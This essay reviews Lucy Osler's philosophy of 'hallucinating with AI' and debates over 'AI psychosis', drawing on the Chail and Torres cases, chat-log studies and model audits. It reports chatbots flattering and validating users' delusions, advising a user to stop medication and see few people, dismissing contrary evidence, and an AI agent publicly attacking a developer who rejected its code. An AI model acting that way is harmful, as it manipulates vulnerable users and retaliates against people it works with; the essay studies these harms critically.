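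According to HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an AI agent submitted code to an open-source software project in February 2026 and, after a developer rejected it, published a personal attack on the developer. Nobody had to ask a chatbot for its opinion, and the attack was public from the start, so it lacked the confiding tone of gossip but threatened the same kind of harm.

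## Distributed delusions and the debate over "AI psychosis"

People usually speak of AI "hallucination" when a chatbot produces something false, such as an invented court case. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler calls this AI hallucinating *at* us. She argues that people can also hallucinate *with* AI, when a false belief, memory or story about themselves takes shape across a person and a chatbot. She calls the result a distributed delusion.

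Her argument starts from distributed cognition. A chatbot can score high on the same criteria as Otto's notebook because it is always within reach, many users trust it, and it can draw on earlier conversations to tailor its answers. If someone routinely remembers with a chatbot's help, the chatbot's error can become an error in the remembering itself. A chatbot also converses like a companion, so its agreement can make a belief feel shared.

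### LLM-Otto and the missing museum

Osler tests the first part of the argument on "LLM-Otto", a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook to remember his favourite places in New York. One day the chatbot's list includes the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which doesn't exist. Otto searches Manhattan for the museum he "remembers" but can't find it. The chatbot might also show him a generated picture of himself there, and he might then seem to recall the visit.

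A critic of distributed cognition can say more simply that the chatbot gave Otto false information and he believed it, as he might have believed a misprinted guidebook. Osler replies that this is more than a false belief, because Otto now remembers his own past differently. But a doctored photograph could also change the memories of someone who had never relied on photographs, so the effect doesn't show that the chatbot is part of Otto's memory. The framework is more useful for explaining why he is so vulnerable to the chatbot's errors. He trusts it and consults it without thinking, which makes it a good memory aid but also means he doesn't catch its errors.

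Osler says readers who reject the framework can still accept her warning about how such errors affect people's sense of themselves and of reality over time. This makes the warning more secure, but it also means the warning doesn't depend on her central claim.

Osler's use of "hallucination" is also open to question. Psychiatrists use the word for false perceptions, such as hearing voices, and "delusion" for false beliefs that persist despite clear evidence. Most of her examples are closer to delusions. She admits that she uses "hallucination" loosely, and suggests that readers who dislike this treat the word as "playful and provocative". Yet she insists that people hallucinate with AI in a non-metaphorical sense, and repeated the point to Nautilus. That is true only if the word is stretched to cover beliefs and memories. Her example closest to a false perception is someone on hallucinogenic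 drugs who hears knocking and asks a chatbot what to do. If the chatbot gives advice without questioning whether anyone is there, the knocking may seem more real. But the drug produces the sound, and the chatbot only supports the belief that it comes from outside.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Osler is more interested in errors that start with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre by British troops at Jallianwala Bagh in India. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, his chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. It called the plan "very wise" and said he was well trained. When he asked whether it still loved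 him knowing he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." Clinicians found that Chail had delusions and heard voices, and a judge later sentenced him for treason.

In Osler's account, Sarai worked partly like a journal, storing Chail's plans and helping him think them through. But Chail also treated it as a quasi-Other, someone who could judge and love him. It could seem to confirm what was real, like the husband who looks up at the thud upstairs, and it could do so whenever Chail wanted.

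Chatbots tend to agree with users, flatter them and build on whatever they say, where a friend might ask awkward questions or look alarmed. The tendency to agree and flatter is known as sycophancy. Osler writes that if a woman asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. A cult can also confirm a false belief, but, as Osler told Nautilus, "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket". Joining a cult also takes effort, and its members have their own contact with the world.

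Psychiatrists have long noticed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term schizophrenia, wrote that none of the "generals" among his patients had ever tried to behave like one. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers thought such patients live in two worlds at once, the delusional one and the ordinary one, and mostly act in line with the ordinary one. Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have made Chail's private world feel shared, and so helped him act on it.

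She calls this speculative, and one case can't settle it. The messages would look much the same if Chail had already made up his mind and wanted company. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study that models how false beliefs grow in conversations with chatbots, argues that encouraging replies don't show that a user became more deluded than he would have with different replies, and that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A friend who argued with Chail might therefore have failed to change his mind, but could still have called the police.

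The case of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, is better evidence that a chatbot can add to a delusion. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a November 2025 article for The Conversation, Osler describes how he asked ChatGPT about the idea that we live in a simulation. It told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. It also advised him to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see few people, and he did. At one point he talked to it for up to 16 hours a day. Unlike Sarai, ChatGPT supplied much of the story. But Torres was also going through a difficult break-up and using a drug that can itself distort perception, so his case doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect either.

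Other writers have so far mostly applied Osler's idea rather than challenged it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the literature on AI-induced psychosis, follows her in shifting attention from isolated false outputs to how users build them into their picture of reality. It adds that a chatbot has capacities a brain lacks, such as endless patience. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) offer a rival explanation, the "amplification spiral". They agree that AI may help construct a delusion, but they attribute this to chatbots copying the user's language, producing highly personal content, and validating what the user says. Their explanation is still a set of hypotheses, but it should be easier to test than Osler's because researchers can vary each of these features and see what changes. It is much harder to design an experiment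 to show whether a delusion is spread across a person and a machine or merely caused by the machine.

### A new disorder or an old one?

Osler put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks in the title of her first paper. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, a May 2026 preprint, she and Kasper Møller Nielsen of the Center for Subjectivity Research in Copenhagen explain what they think is wrong with the term.

Their main complaint is that the term "AI psychosis" covers too much. One group of researchers defines it broadly enough to include any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense use of AI. Someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after long nights with a chatbot would count, even though she may know that her worries are excessive. Grouping patients by what their delusions are about doesn't help either. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease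 may all believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment. The same could be true of people with delusions about ChatGPT.

Nielsen and Osler also doubt that the delusions are new in kind. People have long built the technology of their day into their delusions. In 1810, a London apothecary described how his patient James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, and in 2004 psychiatrists discussed the experience of being a webcam. Nielsen and Osler borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" for this. They accept that a chatbot really does answer, whereas the air loom existed only in Matthews's delusion, but they think this makes the relationship new rather than the illness.

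"AI-induced psychosis" seems more precise, but it implies that the chatbot is the cause. Nielsen and Osler point out that if chatbots could produce psychosis on their own, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use them. Vulnerable people may also be more likely to seek out intense conversations. This is a good argument against treating chatbots as a common cause, or as sufficient by themselves, but they could still cause psychosis in rare cases or contribute to it. Nobody has a reliable count of the cases.

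Nielsen and Osler criticise the psychiatrists Alexandre Hudon and Emmanuel Stip for comparing AI psychosis to the withdrawal from reality seen in schizophrenia, but Hudon and Stip had claimed less than this criticism suggests. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025), they said they used "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label, not as a proposed diagnosis. Others prefer "AI-associated delusions". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this term fits the reported cases better, since most involve delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thinking.

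The label may also do harm, because a user who fears being called psychotic may hide her conversations from the relatives or doctors who could help. Nielsen and Osler add that falling in love with a chatbot may be a predictable response to a product that a company designed to attract affection, and we don't call viewers ill for mourning a film character.

Yet they see a political use for the term, because it draws public attention to companies that release persuasive products with little regulation. Krueger and Osler defended the term "gossip" on similar grounds. "Psychosis" does more harm, though, because it also stigmatizes users, whereas "gossip" mainly embarrasses the companies.

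In her first paper, Osler wrote that there was "ample evidence" that AI was playing a part in these delusions. Nielsen and Osler are more cautious in the new paper, writing that there is no systematic empirical research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. Much of the early discussion relied on journalism. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues drew on 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. Some people in these cases believed they were on a spiritual mission, some believed the AI was sentient or godlike, and others had become attached to it.

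Somewhat better evidence was already available by May 2026. Doctors in San Francisco had published the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that she could bring back her dead brother through a digital avatar he had left behind. Nautilus reports that it was the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal and that she had no history of psychosis. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." Krueger and Osler had argued that mourners who write to a chatbot of the dead know they are pretending, but this woman did not.

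Researchers had also begun to study complete conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes an exchange in which a user discussing AI sentience brought up articles and acquaintances' accounts that counted against it. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Osler had worried that chatbots don't challenge their users, and this one also argued against the people who did. But the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong, so the logs can't show how often this happens or whether the same people would have developed delusions anyway.

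Later work hasn't filled this gap. In July 2026, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* still noted a "dearth" of systematically documented clinical cases, and in August *An Echo Chamber of One* described current understanding as resting largely on media stories and individual case reports.

### From false beliefs to existential drift

Even if "AI psychosis" isn't a new illness, talking to chatbots for months may still affect people. In a 2026 paper, Dohnány and colleagues propose a "technological folie à deux". In a classic *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them. Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot isn't psychotic and so can't take the first person's role. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it doesn't address the mechanism. As *The Dynamics of Delusion* summarises it, the user suggests an idea,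 the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle repeats. Osler had described much the same mutual reinforcement between Chail and Sarai.

Morrin and his colleagues use the term "epistemic drift" for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge. A user might come to trust the chatbot over outside sources or find mainstream views irrelevant. Nielsen and Osler think this concept focuses too much on beliefs. They propose "existential drift", a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, which can occur without delusion.

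They explain it using Husserl's concept of the lifeworld, the familiar, already meaningful world people find themselves in. Other people are part of it from the start, because their perspectives can add to a person's own or correct it. A chatbot has no perspective of its own, but it can seem to offer one.

Suppose a woman in a new job tells a chatbot every evening about small slights. Her colleagues did go to lunch without her, and one did leave her off an email. Each time, the chatbot agrees that this must hurt and helps her work out what it meant. After a few months, the office feels hostile as soon as she walks in, and a friend's suggestion that everyone is just busy sounds naive. She may not believe anything clearly false, but what seems obvious to her has changed.

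Nielsen and Osler think such a drift could go unnoticed, because the chatbot's constant agreement would keep some users from feeling alone in their view. Other users would feel a tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Neither experience amounts to psychosis, in which people also lose the ability to step back and see their view as others would. Members of a cult can drift too, but they have one another, while the chatbot's user has only a partner that builds on her own account. Nielsen and Osler therefore suggest that user and chatbot form a "self-world". Osler seems to be pursuing this idea, since her curriculum vitae lists several talks from spring 2026 on talking to oneself through AI.

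The new paper changes Osler's earlier account less than its vocabulary suggests. She had already argued that a chatbot's agreement can turn a private fantasy into something like a shared reality, and that people with psychosis may welcome this because they feel cut off from everyone else's world. But she had introduced delusions as false beliefs, a definition that she and Nielsen now call superficial. The contrast with Morrin is also narrower than they imply, since his definition mentions confidence in shared reality as well as knowledge. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) also warn that chatbots may blur the boundaries of reality.

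The larger change is that Nielsen and Osler do not use distributed cognition. Existential drift requires only that users experience the chatbot as a quasi-Other, so even someone who denies that Otto's notebook is part of his mind can accept the idea. But they also lose the criteria, such as trust and ease of access, that let Osler compare one user's reliance with another's, and they offer no comparable way to tell how far someone has drifted. Drift that a user doesn't notice would be especially hard to study, because she would report that nothing was wrong. Researchers would have to ask her friends, or compare how she described the same office in March and in September. Nielsen and Osler call the account speculative and ask for empirical work.

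### What Osler thinks should be done

Osler accepts that companies could reduce the problem with guardrails, fact-checking and less sycophancy. But she doubts any safeguard can be complete, because a chatbot can't check what people tell it about their private lives. If a user says she is nervous about tomorrow's presentation, the chatbot has to take her word for it. Osler told Nautilus that she wouldn't want to use a chatbot that asked whether she was sure she was nervous and whether she had checked her calendar. In a statement in the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, she said chatbots lack the experience of the world needed to know when to push back.

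This argument works better for everyday self-deception than for the cases that made "AI psychosis" famous. A chatbot can't find out who started a family argument, but it can question whether Chail is a Sith assassin without knowing anything about his private life. Design does seem to matter in such cases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited ChatGPT models, and research assistants noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and reinforced delusions, while GPT-5 sometimes calmed the user down. But one assistant saw GPT-5 redirect the user and feed the delusion in the same sentence.

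McGill University's *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"* describes a similar test in which London researchers presented eight models with delusions over twelve turns. All the models sometimes went along with the delusions, but Claude Sonnet 4 did the least harm and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most. The article's author repeated one scenario in April 2026 with newer versions. Claude refused to continue and urged him to call someone, while Gemini kept helping with his plan.

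These differences also qualify Osler's argument about money. She holds that companies profit from engagement, that agreeable chatbots keep people engaged, and that companies will therefore sacrifice safety. Her main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI made less sycophantic in August 2025. Users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI soon made it "warmer and friendlier". The episode shows that the commercial pressure is real, but Anthropic and Google need users too, and their chatbots behaved very differently in the McGill test, so the pressure doesn't determine how a chatbot behaves. A chatbot can also be warm without agreeing with everything. OpenAI could say that it restored only the warmth, though Osler told Nautilus that she would wait and see.

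She considers regulation worthwhile and does not think it is too late. She sees hope in California's proposals for time limits, usage flags and age restrictions, and wants rules that anticipate future products. She is particularly worried about advertising, because users may stop noticing adverts inside intimate conversations, as they did with sponsored search results. Psychologists are also pressing for safeguards for vulnerable users, according to the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026).

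Osler enjoys chatbots herself and doesn't want to shame others who do. She told Nautilus that she loves Claude and talks to it as a companion, although it often makes her feel less clever than it is. On gloomy days she thinks perhaps we shouldn't have chatbots at all.

In her Conversation article, Osler suggests asking why people turn to chatbots. She thinks Chail, Torres and a Belgian man who took his own life after confiding his climate anxiety to a chatbot all needed communities that could support them. Company can't replace treatment for someone who is already psychotic, but people who see that person regularly may notice that treatment is needed.
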